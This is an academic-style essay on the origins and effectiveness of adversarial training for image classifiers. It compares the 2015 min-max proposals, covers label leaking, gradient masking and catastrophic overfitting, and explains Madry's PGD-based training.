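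They also argued that Huang and colleagues had left out part of the gradient. The worst perturbation moves when the parameters change, and because it lies on the edge of the ball, the loss has a non-zero slope there. But by Proposition 3 of the strong-adversary paper, the missing part is zero for an exact worst case, because the slope points straight out of the ball and the perturbation can only move along the edge. The objection does apply to the linearized Euclidean perturbations that Huang and colleagues used in practice.

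Ororbia and colleagues tested DataGrad on MNIST, using networks with three hidden layers of 784 units each. They attacked each network with sign perturbations computed from its own gradients. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Training | Clean | Attack of 0.05 per pixel | Attack of 0.1 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| ℓ1 penalty on the weights | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
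| DataGrad, ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

The DataGrad network in the table used λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, so the perturbed images had a weight of only 0.1 in each update. The attacks in the table are still one-step attacks, the same kind used in training.

The squared Euclidean penalty gave much less protection than the ℓ1 penalty. On sign perturbations of 0.1 made from the unregularized network, its accuracy never exceeded 20%, while the best ℓ1 version reached 94%. Much of this gap is probably due to the scale of the penalties, since the settings reported for both versions covered the same range of λ. If all 784 slopes have size 0.01, the ℓ1 norm is 7.84 and the squared Euclidean norm is 0.078, so the squared penalty is a hundred times weaker at the same λ.

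Ororbia and colleagues wrote that earlier researchers had struggled to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights. Their paper, like the 2015 paper, does not cite Drucker and LeCun, who had worked out those derivatives in the early 1990s. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) connected the two lines of work by using "DataGrad" as a short name for Drucker and LeCun's method, double backpropagation. The finite difference remained useful even after software could differentiate twice automatically. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that it was considerably more efficient on large networks.

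## Were the three proposals the same method, and who had it first?

The proposals by Huang and colleagues, Shaham and colleagues, and Lyu and colleagues use the same objective and solve its inner problem by linearization. With the Euclidean norm, their training steps are identical. The three groups had different aims for the method and evaluated it differently. Huang and colleagues made the formula for deep networks public a few days before the others, but Lyu and colleagues had probably written theirs by June. The idea of training against the worst case was older than all three papers.

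### One objective and one training step

| | Huang and colleagues | Shaham and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest total loss after the worst change to each example | The same | The same, written for one example |
| Perturbation set | A ball in any norm, around the image or a hidden layer's output | A set of any shape, with norm balls in the experiments | A ball in the norm with exponent p |
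| Inner solution | Linearize the class probabilities | Linearize the loss | Linearize the loss, then rewrite the result as a gradient penalty |
| Norm used in training | Euclidean | Max norm, Euclidean and absolute sum | Mostly Euclidean |
| Training inputs | Perturbed only | Perturbed only | Perturbed only |
| Measure of success | Accuracy under new attacks on each network, with little loss on clean images | Accuracy on old and new adversarial examples and on clean images | Error on clean images, then error under random noise |

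In training, Huang and colleagues linearized the probability of the correct class, while the other two groups linearized the loss. With cross-entropy, both give the same direction of attack, so all three groups arrive at the same update, with g as the input gradient ∇ₓL and η as the size of the training step:

**θ ← θ − η∇_θL(θ, x + εg/‖g‖₂, y)**

The three methods match slightly less closely for the max norm. Shaham's and Lyu's groups move every pixel with a non-zero slope by ε. The training algorithm in the strong-adversary paper rescales every perturbation to a Euclidean length of c, so the change per pixel depends on the image. Each pixel moves by c/28 if all 784 pixels of a digit have non-zero slopes, but by c/14 if only 196 do.

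The main MNIST networks in the strong-adversary and gradient-regularization papers therefore came from the same procedure, apart from details such as the architecture and the radius. The two groups measured success so differently that someone who read only the results could easily have missed that the algorithm was the same.

### Where the penalty and the perturbed input part

Lyu and colleagues derived a gradient penalty but trained on perturbed inputs, assuming that the two have about the same effect. *Invariant backpropagation*, posted in February 2015, had already described a similar difference between adversarial training and tangent propagation, an older method that makes a network insensitive to chosen transformations of the image. Adversarial training passes a new input through the original network, while tangent propagation passes gradients through a linearized one. Like tangent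 propagation, a gradient penalty uses only the slopes at the original image.

Suppose an adversary can change one pixel by any δ between −ε and ε, and the loss is

L(δ) = 3 + δ − 2δ²

The slope at zero is 1, so the penalized loss is 3 + ε. A one-step attack goes to δ = ε, where the loss is 3 + ε − 2ε². The true maximum is at δ = 0.25, or at δ = ε if ε is smaller.

| ε | Penalized loss | Loss after one step | True maximum |
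|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.125 | 3.125 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.125 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3.125 |

The loss on the clean input is 3. At ε = 0.1 the three quantities are nearly equal. At ε = 1 the penalty overstates the worst case by 0.875, and the supposed worst-case input has a lower loss than the clean input.

This also limits Goodfellow and colleagues' interpretation of adversarial training as minimizing an upper bound on the expected loss under uniform random noise of up to ε per pixel. The true maximum loss is always such a bound, because an average can't exceed the largest value, but the loss at the FGSM point may not be. In this example with ε = 1, the average loss under random noise is 2.33, while the loss at the FGSM point is 2.

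How far the versions can drift apart depends on the radius and the curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and let M be a number such that vᵀHv is never larger in size than M‖v‖² anywhere in the ball. Taylor's theorem then gives, for every allowed change,

|L(x + δ) − L(x) − ⟨g, δ⟩| ≤ ½Mε²

The penalized loss is therefore within ½Mε² of both the true maximum and the loss after one step, so the one-step loss is at most Mε² below the true maximum. Doubling the radius ε quadruples these bounds. In the example M is 4, so ½Mε² is 2ε², which equals the gap between the penalized loss and the one-step loss in every row.

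The penalty overstates the worst case here because the loss curves downwards. In logistic regression, the penalty understates it. For the model with weights (2, −1) and the input (1, 1), the ordinary loss is 0.313 and the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient is 0.807. With a max-norm limit of 0.2, the penalized loss is 0.313 + 0.2 × 0.807 = 0.475, while the true worst case is 0.513, which FGSM reaches exactly. Training on the perturbed input therefore solves the min-max problem for this simple model, but the gradient penalty only approximates it.

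The bound also assumes a smooth loss. All three groups used networks with rectified linear or maxout units, whose slopes can jump. If a jump lies inside the ball, the error can grow in proportion to ε instead of ε².

Different loss values would matter little if both versions moved the parameters in the same direction, but they don't always. Let a parameter θ, now equal to 1, control how strongly the pixel affects the loss:

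L(θ, δ) = 3 + θ(δ − 2δ²)

With ε = 1, the penalized loss is 3 + θ, so training on it lowers θ. The loss after one step is 3 − θ, so training on the perturbed input raises θ. Going from θ = 1 to θ = 2 cuts the one-step loss from 2 to 1 but raises the true maximum from 3.125 to 3.25. With ε = 0.1, both versions correctly lower θ.

The training loop already computes the clean loss, the input gradient and the loss on the perturbed image, which are enough to detect this problem. If the perturbed loss is far below L + ε‖g‖∗, the linear prediction has failed. None of the three groups reported that comparison, so we can't tell from their results whether their radii were nearer the top or the bottom of the table.

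### The idea before November 2015

In December 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training of deep networks, in words, as a way to minimize the largest error an adversary could cause, and compared it to learning to play a game. They wrote out the worst-case loss only for logistic regression, where they solved the inner maximization exactly. Globerson and Roweis had already trained linear classifiers against a worst-case adversary in 2006.

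Two of the three November groups acknowledged Goodfellow's earlier min-max formulation. Shaham and colleagues said they were trying to make his min-max interpretation rigorous. In the final version of their paper, Huang and colleagues noted that Goodfellow's group had discussed the min-max formulation, and that their own formula reduces to Goodfellow's for a linear model with the logistic loss and the max norm. They claimed their formula was more general because it also covers other losses and kinds of perturbation. *Learning With Adversary*, their first version, thanks Goodfellow for discussions but does not mention his group's min-max formulation.

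In July 2015 a group at Kyoto University posted a method that also searches a ball for the worst change but ignores the label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, looked for the change that most alters the network's own prediction. They measured the alteration with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart:

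D(p‖q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

Huang and colleagues used this divergence to compare the objectives. Let y be the distribution that puts all its weight on the correct class, p the network's prediction on the clean image, and p̃ its prediction on the perturbed one. The cross-entropy loss is then D(y‖p), and the methods minimize the following:

- **Goodfellow's mixed loss:** ½D(y‖p) + ½ max D(y‖p̃)
- **Strong adversary:** max D(y‖p̃)
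- **Virtual adversarial training:** D(y‖p) + λ max D(p‖p̃)

In the last formula, λ is the weight of the extra term, and Miyato and colleagues set it to 1. (The maximum in Goodfellow's loss is an idealization of the single FGSM step.) The extra term in virtual adversarial training compares the network's outputs only with each other, so it does not penalize a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. The labelled term has to correct such errors. Because the extra term does not use labels, it also works on unlabelled images, a use that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues later developed in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017).

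Without the label, linearization also no longer gives a direction for changing the input. The divergence is zero at δ = 0, its smallest possible value, so its slope there is zero in every direction. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H now holds the second derivatives of the divergence. Over a Euclidean ball, the change that maximizes this term points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue.

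Forming H for a whole image would take too much computation, so they used power iteration. They began with a random direction d and replaced it with Hd, rescaled to length 1. Each round stretches the part of d along the leading eigenvector more than the rest. If H has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and d = (0.6, 0.8), one round turns d into (0.99, 0.15) and cuts its angle to the leading eigenvector from 53 to 8 degrees. A gradient taken a short distance along d gives Hd without the full matrix. They found one round was enough in their experiments.

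The divergence term in virtual adversarial training is usually much smaller than the increase in loss from a labelled adversary. For the logistic regression example above, a Euclidean change of 0.2 raises the ordinary loss by 0.14, but the divergence reaches only about 0.02. Halving a small radius roughly halves the increase in loss and roughly quarters the divergence. The strong-adversary objective therefore differs from virtual adversarial training in more than its use of labels.

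A revised version of Miyato and colleagues' paper comes closer to the November formula. It defines the labelled adversary as the change to the input, within a ball in any norm, that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and it recovers Goodfellow's method by putting that change into the objective. But the July version had a different title, *Distributional smoothing by virtual adversarial examples*, and this passage may have been added later, so it can't establish that the labelled formula was public by July.

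In October, Nøkland came closest to the training step itself. *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient* drops the clean term from Goodfellow's loss:

F(θ, x, y) = L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

This is the max-norm version of Shaham's algorithm, and it appeared a month earlier. Nøkland wanted a regularizer that could replace dropout, and did not present the method as the solution of a min-max problem. On MNIST, a network with rectified linear units that could not use the arrangement of the pixels had an error of 0.78% with this method, averaged over five runs, compared with 1.40% reported earlier for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the method lowered the error of a convolutional network without dropout from 14.50% to 13.62% with one kind of image preprocessing, but raised it from 15.65% to 17.09% with another.

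Nøkland explained the gains informally. Training on a perturbed image pushes the decision boundary away from the clean image. The next time the image comes up, the nearest boundary may lie in another direction, so repeated training widens the margin in all directions, much as a support vector machine does. This is close to an argument for robustness within a ball around the image, but it includes no formula for the ball and no maximum of the loss over it.

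These methods treat the perturbation as fixed when they update the parameters, although it depends on them, and this step still needed a justification. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the gradient can't account for this dependence in FGSM, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists. They tried smoother perturbations, which let the gradient reflect how the adversary would respond to a parameter change, but these regularized the network less. Miyato and colleagues also tried to include the dependence, found that its derivative was unstable, and got better results by ignoring it. Huang and colleagues justified ignoring it mathematically with their proposition on the gradient of a maximum, although the proposition holds only when the perturbation is the exact worst case. The proposition has a better claim to being new than the training step does.

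### The order of the documents

*Learning With Adversary* went online on 10 November 2015. It contains the general formula, with a separate ball for each example, and is the earliest of the three papers with a firm public date.

Shaham and colleagues finished their manuscript no earlier than 12 November, when, according to their reference list, they accessed the web page for their CIFAR-10 code. They cite Goodfellow and Miyato but not Huang or Nøkland. Two days would have left little time to borrow the formula, build a framework around it and run experiments on two data sets, so they almost certainly arrived at the formula independently.

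The gradient-regularization paper is probably older than its publication date suggests. Lyu and colleagues presented it at the data-mining conference ICDM, which began on 14 November, and the proceedings are dated 5 January 2016. But ICDM's *How to Prepare Your Submissions* (2015) set a deadline of 3 June with no extensions, and the call for papers from ICDM (2015) set 25 August as the latest date for decisions. On that schedule, Lyu's group submitted their work before Miyato's group posted theirs in July, and five months before Huang's preprint.

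The paper's comparisons fit the early date. Lyu and colleagues believed that their 0.78% error on MNIST was a record. In October, Nøkland listed lower errors from papers posted in July, 0.64% for virtual adversarial training and 0.61% for the ladder network. Researchers writing in June could not have known about those results.

The June text probably contained the min-max formula, because the derivation of the penalty starts from that formula and would make little sense without it. The dates don't prove this, since ICDM reviewed submissions in confidence and accepted papers can change before publication.

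The survey by Bai and colleagues credits Huang's group with defining the min-max problem "for the first time". That is defensible for the general, labelled formula in a public text about deep networks, though the group was first by only a few days. It gives them too much credit for the idea, which the group traced to Goodfellow. The survey also cites Huang's paper when it introduces training on adversarial inputs alone, although *Learning With Adversary* cites Nøkland for it.

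The survey by Bai and colleagues further distorts the order by citing the local-stability paper by its journal date, 2018, and presenting it as a robust-optimization view of the problem that Huang's group had defined. The two groups worked independently and released their papers days apart, but the survey makes the local-stability paper look like a follow-up from three years later. Its account of the origins of adversarial training also leaves out Lyu's group, who may have written the formula before anyone else in this dispute.

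## How robust were networks trained this way?

The 2015 robustness figures come from tests against random noise or one-step attacks, so they may be too high. In 2016 and 2017, researchers tried stronger attacks on networks trained with large one-step perturbations and found little or no protection. Later tests show that one-step training works much better when the perturbations are small. The perturbations in the strong-adversary paper were fairly small, so its networks may have been partly robust, but there is no known re-test of them.

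### Warning signs in the 2015 papers

In the local-stability paper, Shaham and colleagues reported about 70% accuracy when FGSM could change each pixel by 0.7, but this can't be a true robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* points out that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every image the same shade of grey. Any classifier then gives every image the same label, which is right about 10% of the time with ten classes. FGSM doesn't find this attack because it moves each pixel by the full 0.7, past the grey value.

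The final version of the strong-adversary paper contains a different warning, in its CIFAR-10 results for networks with batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and spread over a batch of images. The table shows accuracy under perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5. The fixed set contains images perturbed to fool an ordinary network without batch normalization.

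| Network | Clean images | Fixed set | Class-probability attack on the network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 76.9% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary, batch normalization | 88.7% | 79.3% | 73.8% |
| Strong adversary | 86.4% | 83.1% | 75.0% |
| Strong adversary, batch normalization | 89.0% | 86.3% | 75.9% |

Batch normalization alone raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack by 33 points, almost to the level of the strong-adversary network without batch normalization. When both networks used batch normalization, training with the strong adversary added only two points. Huang and colleagues did not explain why.

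If batch normalization had made the network robust, it should also have helped on the fixed set. But the network with batch normalization lost 9.4 points there compared with clean images, and the one without it lost 8.1. The apparent robustness shows up only when the attacker uses the network's own gradients, so batch normalization probably made those gradients a worse guide for the attack. The strong-adversary networks lost only about 3 points on the fixed set, which suggests that their training gave some real protection. This is weak evidence, though, because the fixed images were not very harmful even to the ordinary network. (That network scored 42.0% when the same kind of attack used its own gradients, so the fixed images presumably came from a separate training run.)

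Clean accuracy rose in all six comparisons in Shaham's local-stability paper, which is also unusual, because later robust networks have nearly always lost some. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust image classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Only two of the robust ones were more accurate on clean images, by 0.4 points each. On CIFAR-10, the average loss was 7.6 points for networks built to resist max-norm changes of 8/255, and 3.5 points for those built to resist Euclidean changes of 0.5.

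The gains in clean accuracy suggest that Shaham's training perturbations were too small or too weak to cause the usual loss of clean accuracy, but the gains don't prove that the networks lacked robustness. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) suggested in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps when a network overfits a small data set and hurts when the network already struggles to fit its training data.

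### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues ran the first large test of one-step training. They trained Inception v3, a deep convolutional network, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions and gave these a lower weight in the loss. They reported that this mixture worked better on ImageNet than perturbing the whole batch, as Huang and colleagues had done.

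Their main training attack moved each pixel by ε in the direction that raised the network's predicted probability for its least likely class. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value.

They then attacked the network with the same one-step method and with two iterative methods, which take many small steps, like PGD. The table shows accuracy at ε = 16, with 20 steps for the iterative attacks.

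| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps that raise the loss on the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Under the one-step attack, the trained network was almost as accurate as on clean images. Under the iterative attacks, it was not usefully more accurate than the ordinary network, and under one of them it was slightly less accurate. Even at ε = 2, the iterative attack towards the least likely class cut its accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 23.3% for the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

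### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM instead, the attack made images easier for it to classify. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images that FGSM had changed by ε = 8.

They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the label. If FGSM tends to add a faint pattern to photographs of cats and the opposite pattern to photographs of dogs, a network that sees many such images can learn to identify the class from the pattern instead of the animal. A linear classifier can't do this, because a step along its gradient always raises the loss, but a deep network's response to the full step can be the opposite of what its slope at the clean image predicts.

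The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label. A network trained and tested with the least-likely-class attack was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 73.4% accurate on adversarial images at ε = 8. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more and are harder to recognize. Kurakin and colleagues advised against using FGSM with the correct label to measure robustness, and suggested using the network's own prediction instead of that label.

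All three 2015 papers used the correct label to compute their perturbations, so leaking could have inflated their results. Leaking probably didn't dominate the results in the strong-adversary paper, where accuracy under attack is always below clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues also re-examined the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that leaking was worst at ε = 0.3, where it affected only 79 of 10,000 test digits, far fewer than the attack caused the network to misclassify.

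### Gradient masking

A one-step-trained network can also fail without reading the label from the perturbation. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, noted that one-step training minimizes the loss at the single point that the attack reaches, not the worst loss in the ball. A network can make the loss at that point small by becoming robust throughout the ball. It can also do so by changing its gradients so that the attack lands on a harmless image, in which case

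L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), y) ≪ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)

A network can satisfy the training objective either by becoming robust or by gradient masking. Gradient masking doesn't protect the network, because harmful changes to the input still exist even though the gradients no longer point to them.

A tiny ripple in the loss is enough to cause it. Suppose an adversary can change one pixel by up to 0.3 in either direction, and the loss is

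L(δ) = 0.5 − 1.5δ + 0.02 sin(100δ)

Without the last term, the slope is −1.5 and a one-step attack correctly darkens the pixel. The last term never changes the loss by more than 0.02, but it changes the slope at zero to +0.5. The attack now brightens the pixel by 0.3, where the loss is only 0.03, although darkening it by the same amount (δ = −0.3) would give a loss of 0.97. Training on the brightened image would do almost nothing to correct the network's error on the darkened one.

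Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin's group had trained. They attacked it in several ways at ε = 16 on the same pixel scale. One new attack takes a random step of 8, then computes the gradient and takes another step of 8. The random step moves the image away from any ripples near the original. The table gives the accuracy.

| Attack | Ordinary network | One-step-trained network |
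|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One step, using the gradient of a different network | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |

One-step attacks on the ordinary network were much stronger when they used its own gradient than when they used another network's, but attacks on the trained network worked better with the other network's gradient. Starting with a random step also worked better than following the trained network's gradient twice, so near the original image that gradient was less useful to an attacker than a random direction.

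Other measurements support the same explanation. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradients had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the training had changed where the gradients pointed without making the loss flat. Perturbations computed from the trained network were also less harmful to other networks, which shows that the attack had become weaker.

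Tramèr and colleagues repeated the tests on MNIST with FGSM at ε = 0.3. They used the network's predicted label during training to prevent label leaking, but most of the networks still had the problem. One convolutional network misclassified 4.3% of digits under FGSM and 40.6% when the attack began with a random step. Adding dropout to that network's input pixels brought the two error rates close together, at 11.6% and 11.1%. Training on the random-step attack didn't solve the problem in another network, whose accuracy was over 90% against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD.

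A network made only of fully connected layers, like the two-layer networks in the strong-adversary paper, showed less masking. FGSM reached 16% of the loss achieved by an iterative attack there, compared with 0% on two of the convolutional networks. Tramèr and colleagues attributed this to the network being nearly linear. But it was also less robust, with errors of 25.5% under FGSM and 47.5% with the random step.

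MNIST is an unusually easy test. Over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are fully black or fully white, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most small changes. Tramèr and colleagues added this rounding to an ordinary network, which then misclassified at most 11.4% of digits under an iterative attack with ε = 0.3. Rounding would also limit the Euclidean attacks of 2015. An attack must change a fully black or white pixel by 0.5 to flip its rounded value, so a change with a total Euclidean length of 1.5 can flip at most nine such pixels. A high score on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

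### Why the radius matters

In the saddle-point paper, networks trained on FGSM examples at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. The paper attributes this to label leaking, although Tramèr's MNIST results show that leaking can't be the only cause. At smaller radii, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar examples, so FGSM was a reasonable adversary to train against.

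More recent experiments measured this difference. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) tested plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Accuracy was 74.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, but zero at 10/255. On ImageNet, under a 50-step PGD attack, accuracy fell from 38.2% at 2/255 to 25.9% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255. The network trained at 6/255 still had 48.6% accuracy on clean images, so a test without a strong attack would not have revealed the failure.

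The failure, now known as catastrophic overfitting, can be sudden. In one run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under FGSM jumped at around the thirteenth pass through the data, while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. The same thing happened with another one-step attack, apparently a single step of DeepFool, which moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary of the linearized network. The class-probability attack of Huang and colleagues works similarly. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, moving each pixel by about 7/255 instead of the full 8/255 was enough to avoid the collapse.

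These failures involve larger changes to the image than those tested in the strong-adversary paper. On a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM step of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that Huang and colleagues used. A step of 2/255, where FGSM training still worked, has a length of 0.43. On MNIST, an FGSM step of 0.3 can have a length of 8.4, while Huang and colleagues used 1.5 and Lyu and colleagues used 1.

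The choice of norm may also have helped. Mehouachi and Jabari found that catastrophic overfitting mostly affects max-norm training. In their experiments, one-step Euclidean training remained stable under a 50-step PGD attack. They attribute this overfitting to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, which the Euclidean step follows exactly and FGSM does not. But they used a Euclidean radius of 32/255 (about 0.13), a quarter of the 2015 value of 0.5, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training would also be stable at the larger radius.

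### The missing re-test

The max-norm method of Shaham and colleagues, like FGSM training, replaces each image with its FGSM version, so the tests of FGSM training are nearly tests of that method too. They show that it can work at small radii and fail at large ones. But the local-stability paper doesn't give its training radii, so we can't tell from these tests how robust its networks were.

No known study has re-tested the Euclidean training of Huang and colleagues against PGD or AutoAttack. Kurakin and colleagues included a one-step Euclidean method in a comparison on ImageNet, and the resulting network was only 22.5% accurate under a one-step sign attack with ε = 16. But their formula limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to ε, so the training perturbations were several hundred times shorter than those of the sign attack. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Euclidean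 training performs at a useful radius.

The reported accuracy can still be compared with that of newer networks, because the radius is measured on almost the same scale. Huang and colleagues subtracted 117 from each CIFAR-10 pixel value and divided the result by 256. The subtraction doesn't affect the size of a change, and the division gives the pixel values a range of almost exactly 1. Their radius of 0.5 is therefore nearly the same as the Euclidean radius of 0.5 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with AutoAttack.

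| CIFAR-10, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with batch normalization, 2015 | 88.7% | 73.8% | One step |
| Strong adversary, 2015 | 86.4% | 75.0% | One step |
| Strong adversary with batch normalization, 2015 | 89.0% | 75.9% | One step |
| Average of 20 RobustBench models, 2019–2024 | 91.8% | 76.4% | AutoAttack |
| Best RobustBench model | 95.5% | 87.3% | AutoAttack |

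The RobustBench figures come from Bunzel. Huang and colleagues cropped the images to 28 × 28 pixels and chose their own test set at random, so their data differ from RobustBench's, but the differences are unlikely to matter much here.

On the reported figures, the 2015 defence was within a point or two of the average for networks published four to nine years later. The undefended network with batch normalization was only 2.6 points below that average, which is hard to believe for a network trained without adversarial examples. The one-step attack must have missed many of that network's errors, and it may have missed many of the defended networks' errors too.

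The FGSM results at 2/255 give another reason to doubt the 75.0% figure. Every change within that max-norm limit has a Euclidean length below 0.5, so an adversary with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 can make all of those changes and others. For 75.0% to be a true robust accuracy, the 2015 network would have to do as well against this stronger adversary as Mehouachi and Jabari's network did against the weaker one.

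A strong re-test can also confirm a published figure. The saddle-point paper reported 45.8% accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD at 8/255. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reported about 45% for the same defence under several versions of PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. Huang and colleagues put their code online, so others could retrain the 2015 networks and test them the same way.

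## What did the 2017 paper add to a formula already in print?

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the saddle-point paper, kept the objective of the 2015 papers but trained against a much stronger attack. Madry's group ran experiments suggesting that this attack solves the inner maximization well enough for training. Other researchers have since attacked the resulting networks many times, and the main robustness figures have stayed within a few points of those first reported.

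### The parts that already existed

The 2017 objective averages the worst-case loss over the data distribution, while the 2015 objectives sum it over the training examples. The difference is small in practice, because a training algorithm has only the examples. All three 2015 groups derived FGSM, or a close variant, by linearizing the loss, and updated the parameters on perturbed images alone. Madry's group used Danskin's theorem to justify the same parameter update.

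The attack also predated the saddle-point paper. Madry's group cite Kurakin and colleagues in the conference version for the multi-step form of FGSM, which they describe as essentially projected gradient descent (PGD). Shaham's group named PGD as a possible solver in 2015, and Tramèr and colleagues posted an attack with a random first step in May 2017, a month before the saddle-point paper.

Kurakin's group had trained on multi-step examples on ImageNet and found no benefit, while Madry's group found a large one on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two studies used different data and Kurakin's group kept clean images in every batch.

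Nobody had shown that training with the formula could achieve the robustness it offers in theory. If the highest cross-entropy loss anywhere in the ball around an image is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half at every point in the ball, and no allowed change can fool the network. But an attack gives only a lower bound on that highest loss, so the formula's usefulness depends on how close the attack comes to the true maximum.

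### Projected gradient descent with a random start

For the max norm, the attack starts from a random change δ₀ inside the ball and repeats

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns δ to the ball by cutting any entry above ε back to ε and raising any entry below −ε to −ε. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255, Madry's group trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps:

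1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −8 and 8.
2. Compute the input gradient at the changed image.
3. Move every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to exactly 8 away.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has moved seven times.
6. Update the parameters on the final image, with the original label.

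The 2017 paper's MNIST experiments used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. The extra passes made training take roughly 8 times as long as usual on CIFAR-10 and 41 times as long on MNIST.

A one-pixel example shows what the small steps and the random start do. Let the limit be 0.3 and the loss be

L(δ) = 1 + 0.1δ + 8δ² − 100δ⁴

This curve has a peak near δ = 0.2 and a slightly lower one near δ = −0.2.

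| Attack | Start | End | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| PGD, three steps of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.18 |
| PGD, three steps of 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.2 | 1.14 |

FGSM lowers the loss below its clean value of 1, so it makes the image easier to classify. Both PGD runs find harder images, on opposite sides of the original. The two peaks they reach differ by only 0.04, so a network would learn something useful from either image.

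Madry's group saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times for each batch. Training passes through the data many times, and each pass starts the attack on every image from a new random point, so the attack finds different peaks in the loss anyway.

### The restart experiment

Shaham's group had called the inner problem intractable, and gradient steps can stop at a poor local maximum. Madry's group tested how often this happens by running PGD from many random points in the ball around the same image.

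Madry et al. ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. They did this for an ordinary network and a PGD-trained network on each data set. For a given image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range, with no extreme outliers. They were also far lower on the PGD-trained networks.

The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as one would expect for two random points in the ball, which on MNIST with ε = 0.3 is a Euclidean distance of about 6.9. The changes to the input were also nearly perpendicular to each other. The loss dipped along the straight line between two peaks, which confirms that the peaks were separate, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point in the ball.

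Some of the harmful changes even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. A linear approximation predicts that such a change will lower the loss, so no one-step attack like those of 2015 could have found it.

These results don't prove that the inner problem is easy. PGD finds only the peaks that gradient steps reach, so all 100,000 runs could have missed a narrow peak with a much higher loss, as Madry's group acknowledged. The 2015 authors were right that nobody could guarantee an exact solution, but on this evidence they were wrong to conclude that they had to settle for a single linearized step.

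### The conjecture about gradient-based attacks

The narrow range of losses led Madry's group to conjecture that no attack that relies only on input gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every such attack. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that the attacker uses only first derivatives of the loss.

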